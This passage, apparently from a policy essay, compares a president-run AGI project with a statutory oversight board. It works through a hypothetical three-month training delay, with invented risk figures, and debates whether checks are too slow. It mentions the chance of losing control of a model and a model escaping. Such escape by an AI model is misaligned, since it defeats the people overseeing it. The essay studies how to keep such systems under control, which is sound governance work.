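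The public would still have to trust the inspectors, and people are more likely to trust them if some are chosen by the party they vote for. Belfield's allied project would add observers from other governments, whom neither American party could fire, and he thinks it would be harder to misuse than a purely national one. But each additional government with access would give China's spies another target.

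### A three-month delay

Aschenbrenner describes a dilemma in which safety tests are ambiguous, a three-month delay has been proposed, and news arrives that China has stolen the current model. This would unfold differently under a president than under a board.

Suppose the project's risk team puts the chance of losing control of the next model at 4 percent if training starts now and 2 percent after a delay, while intelligence officers think waiting would raise the chance of China building AGI first by 10 percentage points. (These numbers are invented, and real ones would be much less certain.) The delay removes 2 points of one risk and adds 10 of the other, so it is worthwhile only if China building AGI first would be less than a fifth as bad as losing control. No test can settle how bad each outcome would be, so it matters a great deal who makes that judgment.

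In a project run from the White House, the safety team takes its warning to the director, who owes his job to the president and could soften or withhold it. If the director passes it on, the president can hear from him and the intelligence agencies that afternoon, weigh both dangers together, and decide by the evening. Everyone in the room knows that the president made the decision.

Nobody outside has to know a decision was made. If the president goes ahead and the model escapes, the other party will accuse him of gambling to announce a success before an election. He may have had better reasons, but the only people who can confirm them work for him. If he waits and China catches up, he has the same problem with the hawks in his own party.

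Under a statutory board like the one Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, a junior engineer could stop the training run through a duty officer. Staff would justify the stop to the auditors and the risk team within an hour, and the board would hear of it within several more hours if the threat looked credible. Anyone who wanted to continue would then have to show that it was safe. Ambiguous test results would not be enough, so the run would probably stay paused. With the seven-seat board described above, the run would stay paused even if all four members from the president's party voted to resume it.

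Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board to consider only technical safety and leave policy toward China to the president and his diplomats. During a pause, they would tell China that the United States had stopped, share evidence of the danger if they could, and try to negotiate a treaty. She admits that the two subjects are hard to separate. A board member who thought China was about to win would probably find the safety tests more reassuring.

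The president could fire the three members who voted to wait, but he would still have only four votes. If he ordered the engineers to start anyway, they would have to decide whether to break a published law. Congress could also let him overrule the board if he gave written reasons and told the committee's members from both parties within a day. He could then act in a real emergency and would have less reason to challenge the board in court. A reckless president could still go ahead, but the opposition would know while there might still be time to object.

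### The objection that checks are too slow

The usual objection is that a project with this many checks would lose the race to build AGI. Roberts relied on a version of this objection in *Slaughter*, where he quoted Alexander Hamilton and wrote that putting several people in charge makes a government slower and hides who is to blame. The Congressional Research Service warns that supermajority rules could stop an agency from acting quickly, or at all.

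The concern about blame is fairly simple to address by recording how each member votes and requiring the president to sign anything that overrules them. The concern about speed is harder to address. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's rules, stopping a dangerous run would be quicker because nobody would need to reach the president first, but starting one would be slower. Her board would vote before the main phase of training, after it, and before anyone used the model inside the project. If each vote took a week, a new model would take three weeks longer, which is about a seventh of a five-month lead over other countries.

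The board could save some of that time by agreeing in advance which test results would count as safe and by reviewing evidence during training. Governments can also speed up their communications when they care enough. Hastings-Woodhouse cites the CRITIC system, which sends urgent intelligence warnings to the president. In its first year, the system cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one.

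But reading a safety case takes much longer than delivering a warning. Hastings-Woodhouse estimates that if AI made research 30 times faster, people might need at least 30 times as many hours to review it. She would therefore put a hard limit on how much the project could use AI to speed up its own work. The Harrises also want strong oversight, but they insist on speed because they think the race with China has already begun. If they are right, a president would be under the most pressure to lift Hastings-Woodhouse's limit just as the project was becoming powerful enough to keep him in office.
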